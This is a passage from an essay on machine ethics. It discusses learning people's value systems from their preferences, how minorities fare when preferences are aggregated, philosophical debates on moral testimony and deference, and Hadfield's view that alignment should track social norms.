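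When two people behave differently, they may disagree about how important a value is or about what it requires. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues separate the two in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They call the meaning of a value its grounding, which is a score for how well each possible behaviour serves that value. A person's value system is the set of weights the person gives to each value.

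In their example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, which reflects travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, which reflects fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Drivers can agree on all four scores and still choose different routes. A driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability gets

$$2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4,$$

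so she takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about time. She would go through the centre only if she counted efficiency more than 2.67 times as much as sustainability. The weights also depend on the units. If the scores for time were ten times as large, the same driver would have a tenth of the weight on efficiency.

The 2017 learner was given what each action was worth to everyone, but this algorithm has to learn its scores. Experts compare pairs of behaviours on one value at a time, for example by judging which of two responses to a fire is more professional and by how much. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these comparisons, and inverse reinforcement learning then uses the scores to infer from each agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value.

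Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. In one simulation, firefighters had to balance professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against saving lives at all costs. The algorithm recovered the weight each agent placed on these two values to within 0.002. In the other simulation, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm matched every driver's routes but sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, and the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

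Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so the two motives are as hard to tell apart as favouritism and a liking for short errands. This is true even though the researchers gave the algorithm the drivers' exact policies instead of a sample of trips. The error would matter on roads where speed and fuel economy conflict. If two routes were equally comfortable, the real driver would never accept a slower one to save fuel, but a robot with the estimated weights would if the fuel saving were more than about three times the loss of time, on the simulation's scales.

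### Sorting people by what they choose

Oliveira and colleagues started with two ethnic groups and looked for each group's values. Researchers can also start with individual choices and look for groups of people who share values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues argue that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society. They describe a society by one shared grounding and several value systems, and assign each member to one of the value systems. They tried the method on real data about choices between train journeys.

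*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to decisions that unfold over many steps. Its algorithm starts with a rough set of value systems and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then adjusts the grounding and the value systems to fit the people assigned to them, reassigns everyone and repeats. As the algorithm learns, people compare new behaviours it has tried.

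Two measures pull the result in opposite directions. Representativeness is the share of a person's preferences that their assigned value system predicts correctly, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar value systems disagree. A society with a separate value system for every person would be very representative but not concise. The algorithm tries to minimize

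$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}},$$

which gives priority to representing people accurately.

The tests again used simulated agents. In a firefighting simulation with 15 agents and five value systems, the algorithm usually found four groups and predicted 97 per cent of preferences it had not trained on, compared with 92 per cent for an existing method. In a driving simulation, 28 agents held 14 value systems, two agents to each. The algorithm found only four to six groups but still predicted 91 per cent of preferences. It was less accurate at learning what the values meant, and its comfort scores matched the agents' in only 75 per cent of comparisons.

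These simulated societies satisfied the algorithm's main assumptions, including that everyone means the same thing by each value. Each firefighter also provided 600 comparisons, half of them for testing, before the algorithm asked any further questions. Few people would answer that many questions for a household robot, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer.

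### Teaching a population's trade-offs to a language model

Language models can take on a population's moral trade-offs more directly when they are trained on its decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,960 examples of people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Training on these examples brought the models' choices substantially closer to that population's. For example, the models had favored patients who drank less too weakly, and after training they chose those patients about as often as people did.

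None of the models' answers expressed indecision before the training, but a substantial fraction did afterwards. This matters for learning from groups because a 50–50 split in forced choices can arise either because everyone is torn or because half the population is sure of one answer and half of the other. Letting people say they are undecided helps distinguish these cases. But a single model that has learned both answers from a divided population still has to give each user one of them, and nothing makes it more likely to give the answer that user would give.

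### How minorities fare

When a machine learns from a community, its designer decides who belongs to the community and how much each member counts. In Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, people who handled more onions counted more, because each onion produced one training sequence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' measures count every agent equally. The 2017 learner gives each person a weight based on its concern for them.

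To compare the effects, suppose 90 people in a village of 100 give the all-people principle a weight of 0.1, and the other ten give it 0.6. A learner takes a weighted average of everyone's weights. (Matching average behaviour, as the onion agents do, only approximates this.) When it weights people by its concern for them, it has a concern of 0.2 for each villager and an additional attachment of 10 to its caregiver. These values stay fixed except in the last row, where its concern for each member of the minority falls to 0.05.

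| How the learner counts people | Minority's share of the influence | Learner's weight on all people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | 10% | 0.150 |
| By data, with each minority member supplying half as much | 5% | 0.126 |
| By concern, with a caregiver from the minority | 40% | 0.300 |
| By concern, with a caregiver from the majority | 7% | 0.133 |
| By concern, with a caregiver from the majority and the minority treated as outsiders | 2% | 0.109 |

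Counting everyone once gives the minority its proportional share, but the resulting weight of 0.150 is close to the majority's view and far from the minority's. Every robot in the village would also have the same values, including those living with minority families. Weighting people by how much data they provide has a similar effect, and also disadvantages people who play less or avoid the robot because they distrust it.

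If robots weight people's values by how much they care about each person, a minority can pass on its values to the robots in its own homes. But if the majority's robots learn to treat the ten villagers as outsiders, they will give almost no weight to the villagers' values. The influence of a minority scattered among many households therefore depends on how much its neighbours' robots care about it.

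An algorithm that sorts people by their choices could discover the ten villagers and give them their own value system, and it probably would if it had plenty of clean data. But its main measure, representativeness, is an average, so overlooking a small group barely lowers it. If the minority disagrees with the majority on a fifth of all comparisons, a single value system that fits the majority perfectly still has a representativeness of 0.98. With only two dissenters in the village, it would be 0.996. Ignoring those two lowers the score by 0.004, which is less than the typical variation of 0.010 to 0.013 between runs of the same algorithm in the simulations. A designer could also report how well the algorithm predicts the choices of the person it represents worst. That figure would be 80 per cent whether there were ten dissenters or two, which would reveal the problem.

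Another difficulty arises when people understand the same value differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Their method for societies first looks for the single meaning that best fits everyone's judgements on average, and then for the weight each group gives to each value. If most villagers think fairness means returning favours, while a minority think it means sharing the work equally, the algorithm would adopt the majority's meaning. When the minority refused exchanges that count as fair under that meaning, the algorithm would tend to assign them a low weight for fairness, as if they cared little about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared meaning may fail in multicultural societies.

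Even if the algorithm groups people perfectly, it doesn't determine what the robot should do when members of different groups disagree. It produces a separate policy for each group, which works well if the robot can serve each person according to their own values. This doesn't help when a majority villager and a minority villager both want the robot on Saturday and disagree about what people owe strangers. The 2017 learner can resolve such a conflict because it ends up with one set of weights, but the resolution depends on whom it cares about.

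The choice matters most when the disagreement is about how to treat the minority. If 90 villagers see nothing wrong with excluding the other ten, counting everyone once gives those ten a tenth of the say in whether the robot excludes them too. Counting by concern could give them more or much less. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a community's prejudices, and they suggest filtering what it observes and does. A filter against discrimination would protect the ten in either case, but the designer would have to take the filter's rules from outside the village.

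## Whether values matched to other people's amount to a moral view

If the learning works, a robot ends up with the same moral weights as the people it cares about. It favors relatives over strangers as much as they do, even when none of them is watching. Many people acquired their morals in much the same way, which is a reason to say the robot now has a moral view. But it may only have an accurate copy of other people's views. Philosophers have argued about a similar case in which an adult accepts a moral claim because somebody else believes it.

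### Taking a moral claim on trust

A woman asks a reliable friend whether it is wrong to eat meat. The friend says it is, and the woman believes her without asking why. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a claim like the friend's, given without reasons, pure moral testimony. Many people find it odd for the woman to trust her friend about this, even if the friend is right, but would not mind if she trusted her friend about whether animals can suffer.

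A learner with external alignment does something similar, although nobody tells it anything. According to *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, a person defers to someone else by coming to believe something merely on discovering that the other person believes it. The learner defers in this sense, because it discovers people's weights from their choices and adopts them. It has weaker evidence than the woman does, because her friend has stated a view, while a choice may not reflect the chooser's view. For example, an owner who sends her robot to her brother may be giving in to him against her better judgement.

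Alison Hills first set out her objection in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She thinks that people who take moral claims on trust lack moral understanding, a grasp of why a claim is true. A woman who understands why she should help her brother can follow an explanation of the reason and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, and do the same in similar cases. People usually acquire these abilities through practice rather than by being told.

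Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases and partly because it affects the moral worth of what they do. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives customers the right change out of self-interest, so he does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. Hills says much the same of a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right.

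The 2017 learner meets these standards fairly well when it judges particular cases. If it could talk, it could explain that it helped the brother because he is family, and it could apply the same reason to a cousin it had never met. Unlike the shopkeeper who only does as he is told, it also responds directly to the brother's needs, because the brother's welfare is part of its utility function.

The 2017 learner has only a poor answer to why family should count at all, which is that the people it cares about think it should. If they changed their minds, it would too. Suppose the owner has a foster brother she grew up with and a half-brother she has never met. If family matters because of a shared life, the foster brother has the stronger claim, and if it matters because of blood, the half-brother does. A learner that understood why family matters could work out which brother has the stronger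 claim, but the 2017 learner can't because its designer has already defined who counts as kin.

A weight on a principle is therefore not a reason. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe each principle as giving a reason for how to act towards someone, and this seems right, since the owner's reason for helping is that he is her brother. The weight sets how strongly that reason counts, and one can still ask why it should count that much. Many people would struggle to answer too, but most would have something to say about the foster brother.

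### In defence of relying on others

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that there is no general problem with taking moral claims on trust. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They know that they stand to gain, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. If they thought about it more themselves, their self-interest might just influence them again. Other people may also have more practice at recognizing unfairness. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by seeing many of them.

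She explains the more disturbing examples differently. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. Something is badly wrong with Sam if he has to ask, but since he doesn't know, phoning is his best option. A machine with no moral weights starts out even more ignorant than Sam, and almost anyone could improve its judgement.

David Enoch makes a stronger case for relying on others in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He argues that people have a duty to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, at least when all else is equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a robot would treat people wrongly in three out of ten hard cases if it used its own judgement, but in only one if it followed a wise neighbour. The people wronged in the two extra cases would take little comfort in the robot having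 thought for itself.

Hills accepts part of this. A temperate person can stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop shouldn't try to imitate her. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow advice. Howell suggests in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that deferring might almost always be the right thing to do and still be worse than gaining the same knowledge for oneself. On any of these views, a machine could reasonably begin by deferring. The dispute is over whether a machine that only ever deferred would lack anything important.

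Hills reports that Howell also worries about character, because someone may learn from testimony that it is right to help the needy and still feel no urge to do it. The 2017 learner avoids this problem, since any weight it adopts immediately affects its preferences.

But even Sliwa's defence does not cover external alignment as it stands. In one of her examples, Eleanor asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong. Sliwa then imagines Eleanor as a self-conscious teenager who asks only to fit in. This Eleanor cares whether her friends think it is wrong, not whether it is, so she is not really asking for moral advice. The matching objective has the same fault, because it rewards the learner for agreeing with the people it values and has no term for whether they are right. Sliwa (2016) holds that a morally worthy action requires both concern to do what is right and knowledge that the action is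 right. People who rely on testimony can have both, but a learner that sets its weights only to agree with others does so without the concern to do what is right.

Sliwa also thinks that testimony can't settle controversial questions. Eleanor could easily have asked an equally sensible friend who saw nothing wrong with eating meat. How far to favour relatives is controversial too. The learner averages many people's views, so it doesn't depend on any one friend, but its answer still depends on whom it happens to love.

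A designer could fix the first fault by having the learner treat other people's weights as evidence about the right weights. The learner would then have to judge how good each person's evidence was.

### When the most loved person is the worst guide

Consider a boy whose grandfather has raised him alone, with great kindness. The grandfather believes that the people across the river are thieves, and he gives people in general a weight of 0.05. The boy also knows a nurse who has worked on both sides of the river for thirty years and gives people in general 0.5, and a teacher who gives them 0.45. His concern is 8 for his grandfather and 1 for each of the others. If he matches their values, his weight will be

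$$\frac{8 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.45}{10} = 0.135.$$

Now suppose there is a right weight to put on people in general, and that the grandfather's judgements about strangers typically miss it by 0.4 while the other two people's typically miss it by 0.1. If their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the best estimate averages the three judgements, weighting each by one over the square of its typical error. The grandfather's judgement then counts for 6.25 and the others for 100 each, so the boy should put a weight of about 0.46 on people in general.

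Love has some value as a guide. The grandfather has been good to the boy for years and has little reason to mislead him, while a stranger might. A small child who can't yet judge anyone's character may have no better rule. But the grandfather's kindness at home is weak evidence of how he treats people he doesn't love, and the boy's affection will make this harder to see. In another of Sliwa's examples, Susan can't decide whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. Sliwa observes that people tend to make excuses for their friends, so Susan does well to ask someone else.

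The boy has no obvious way to find out how far off each person is. If he knew the right weight, he could measure their errors, but then he would not need a guide. He could trust the people who agree with most others, but in a village full of people like his grandfather, the nurse would seem the least reliable.

He would do better to look for signs of reliability that don't depend on moral weights. He can find out whether the people across the river really steal more than anyone else, who has experience of them, and who stands to gain from a particular answer. These checks would probably lead him to trust the nurse more. But someone could know all the facts, have nothing to gain, and not care what happens to the people across the river. The checks are also not entirely neutral, because a person who puts family first may think that a disinterested outsider cannot understand what families owe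 each other.

The boy could also test people on easy cases, and distrust anyone who would let a child drown to save a suit. His grandfather would pass unless the drowning child came from across the river, and he and the nurse might disagree about whether that case was easy. So weighting people by reliability requires some moral standard that the learner doesn't yet have, though a much simpler one than a full set of weights. For a machine, the designer would have to supply that standard.

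The boy need not trust or distrust his grandfather about everything. Hills points out that a good guide to one question need not be right about every other. She recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it, and who should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. If $r_i^p$ is how reliable person $i$ is about principle $p$, the learner could set

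$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i r_i^p\, w_i^p}{\sum_i r_i^p}.$$

The boy could then learn about family mainly from his grandfather and about strangers mainly from the nurse. But the weights would no longer automatically add up to 1. He would have to rescale them, so he might not keep both guides' views in full.

Harman (2019) speculates in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that anyone who receives false moral testimony always has some evidence against it. The boy might see a hungry child across the river and begin to doubt his grandfather. A learner with only the matching objective could know exactly how much the child was suffering without changing its weights, because it learns them only from other people's weights. Internal alignment could change the weights if the boy became fond of the child.

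### Criteria for calling a machine's behaviour moral

Knoks and Slavkovik ask when a machine's behaviour qualifies as moral, rather than whether the machine understands morality. They take their criteria from metanormative theory, which studies what morality has in common with other standards, such as self-interest. They argue that a reinforcement learning agent needs a distinct reward function for morality. On their account, a moral policy is one that maximises this reward, and the agent's actions are moral if they follow such a policy.

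Knoks and Slavkovik also favour systems that can explain a verdict by the reasons for and against it. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but see a child drowning, you should save the child. The promise still counts as a reason, which helps explain why you may feel that you owe your friend an apology. They also want a machine to take account of different kinds of reasons, whose relative importance can change from one situation to another. They think an approach is more promising the better it fits these criteria, though they don't regard the criteria as decisive.

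Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man system fails the first criterion. They wanted it to play well without eating ghosts, so they had it learn a reward function from demonstrations of that behaviour. But this function combined ordinary game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts. Since no part of the system represented morality alone, Knoks and Slavkovik see no basis for calling its behaviour moral.

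Using the matching objective as the reward function works no better, because the objective measures agreement. The agent's best policy might then include persuading everyone who disagrees with it, and we would have to call that persuasion morally right if it succeeded.

The learner's utility function is a better candidate for a moral view, though it also mixes morality with self-interest, because the self is one of its six principles. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize a similar choice by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who treat an agent's own achievement as an ethical value. But the 2017 function keeps its parts separate, so a designer could use some of them to build a moral function.

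For example, the owner would not lend her robot to a stranger if the loan would reduce her welfare by 10 and increase his by 30. A separate moral function could give her welfare the same weight as his, 0.1, since she is one person among others. Lending would then be worth $-1 + 3 = 2$. By this standard she ought to lend the robot but keeps it out of self-interest. The original function can't describe this familiar conflict, because it assigns lending only one value.

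A machine could also use the moral function to explain why lending was right. If the borrower were her brother, it could say that the benefit of 30 counts for 6 because he is kin, 3 because he belongs to her group and 3 because he is a person. It could not explain why kinship counts, but this matters less to Knoks and Slavkovik than to Hills. They say that this explanation must come from a substantive moral theory, and that people with different theories can agree about the reasons in a particular case. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both cite the fact that people are dying as a reason to donate to Doctors Without Borders.

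The learner does worse on the last criterion. Its weights are the same in every situation, so it can't account for a parent who should stop favouring her own child on a school trip. A designer could make each principle apply only in certain roles, but the learner would then have to infer which roles from people's behaviour.

Meeting these criteria does not make a machine good. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a thought experiment by Abel and colleagues in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, and killing earns the higher reward in one possible state. They find the moral theory very odd but count it as a strength that the system has an ethical function at all. A learner that took its weights from a demagogue could also satisfy the criteria.

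### Shared norms instead of individual values

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who has taught law for decades, thinks it is a mistake to extract values from people's heads and put them into machines. In *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), she argues that human groups depend on shared judgements about what is acceptable. These judgements come from institutions, which for her include everyday conversation and custom as well as courts. They also keep changing, as the norms about wearing masks did during the Covid pandemic. She therefore wants machines to have normative competence, the ability to enter any community and work out what its members accept, as people can in a foreign country without a list of the rules.

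Hadfield thinks a newcomer should pay particular attention to what people punish, since punishment sustains a community's norms. Her laboratory is testing whether attending to punishment helps artificial agents discover its rules, including "silly rules" that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

A norm in this sense differs from the group norm in the 2017 model, which is an average of individual weights. Suppose everyone in a village privately cares about strangers, but each villager expects the others to disapprove of helping strangers. Nobody helps, and anyone who did would face criticism. The villagers' average weight on strangers may be high even though their shared norm is against helping them.

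Hadfield's approach has advantages over matching individuals' values. When the owner and her brother disagree about what strangers are owed, a community may have a way to settle the matter even if nobody can show who is right. Norms also vary with people's roles, so a competent robot would know that a parent is not allowed to put her own child first while chaperoning. The approach also avoids having engineers choose everyone's values, which Hadfield considers undemocratic and unstable.

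Predicting what a community will punish is different from having a moral view. Hadfield uses "normative" to mean only that a system labels some actions acceptable and others not. A machine that learned these labels would avoid cruelty for the same reason it avoided breaking a silly rule. Knoks and Slavkovik note that researchers who build norm-following agents usually just stipulate that the norms are moral, and doubt that this captures what morality is.

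Unjust norms are a more serious problem. In Huckleberry Finn's society, people agreed that runaway slaves should go back to their owners. A normatively competent machine would have reported Jim. If it had also learned to punish what its neighbours punished, it would have punished Huck for hiding him. A machine that matched the townspeople's values might have done the same, but an attachment to Jim could at least have changed its weights.

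Hadfield grants that some value systems are terrible and calls this "the human problem". In Hadfield's view, people have to reform their institutions, and machines should follow the institutions people have. This division of labour is reasonable as long as machines don't make reform harder. But reform often begins with people who break a norm and get away with it. If neighbours notice one breach in ten and machines detect all of them, far fewer people will dare to break the norm.

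A member of Hadfield's audience also worried that institutions could lose touch with people once machines help to run them. She replied that a machine can align with institutions without participating in them. But a machine that punishes people for breaking norms does participate. A designer could build machines that obey norms without enforcing them, though Hadfield observes that people who fail to punish a violation are often punished themselves. A machine that let Huck go unpunished would also have been breaking one of his town's norms.
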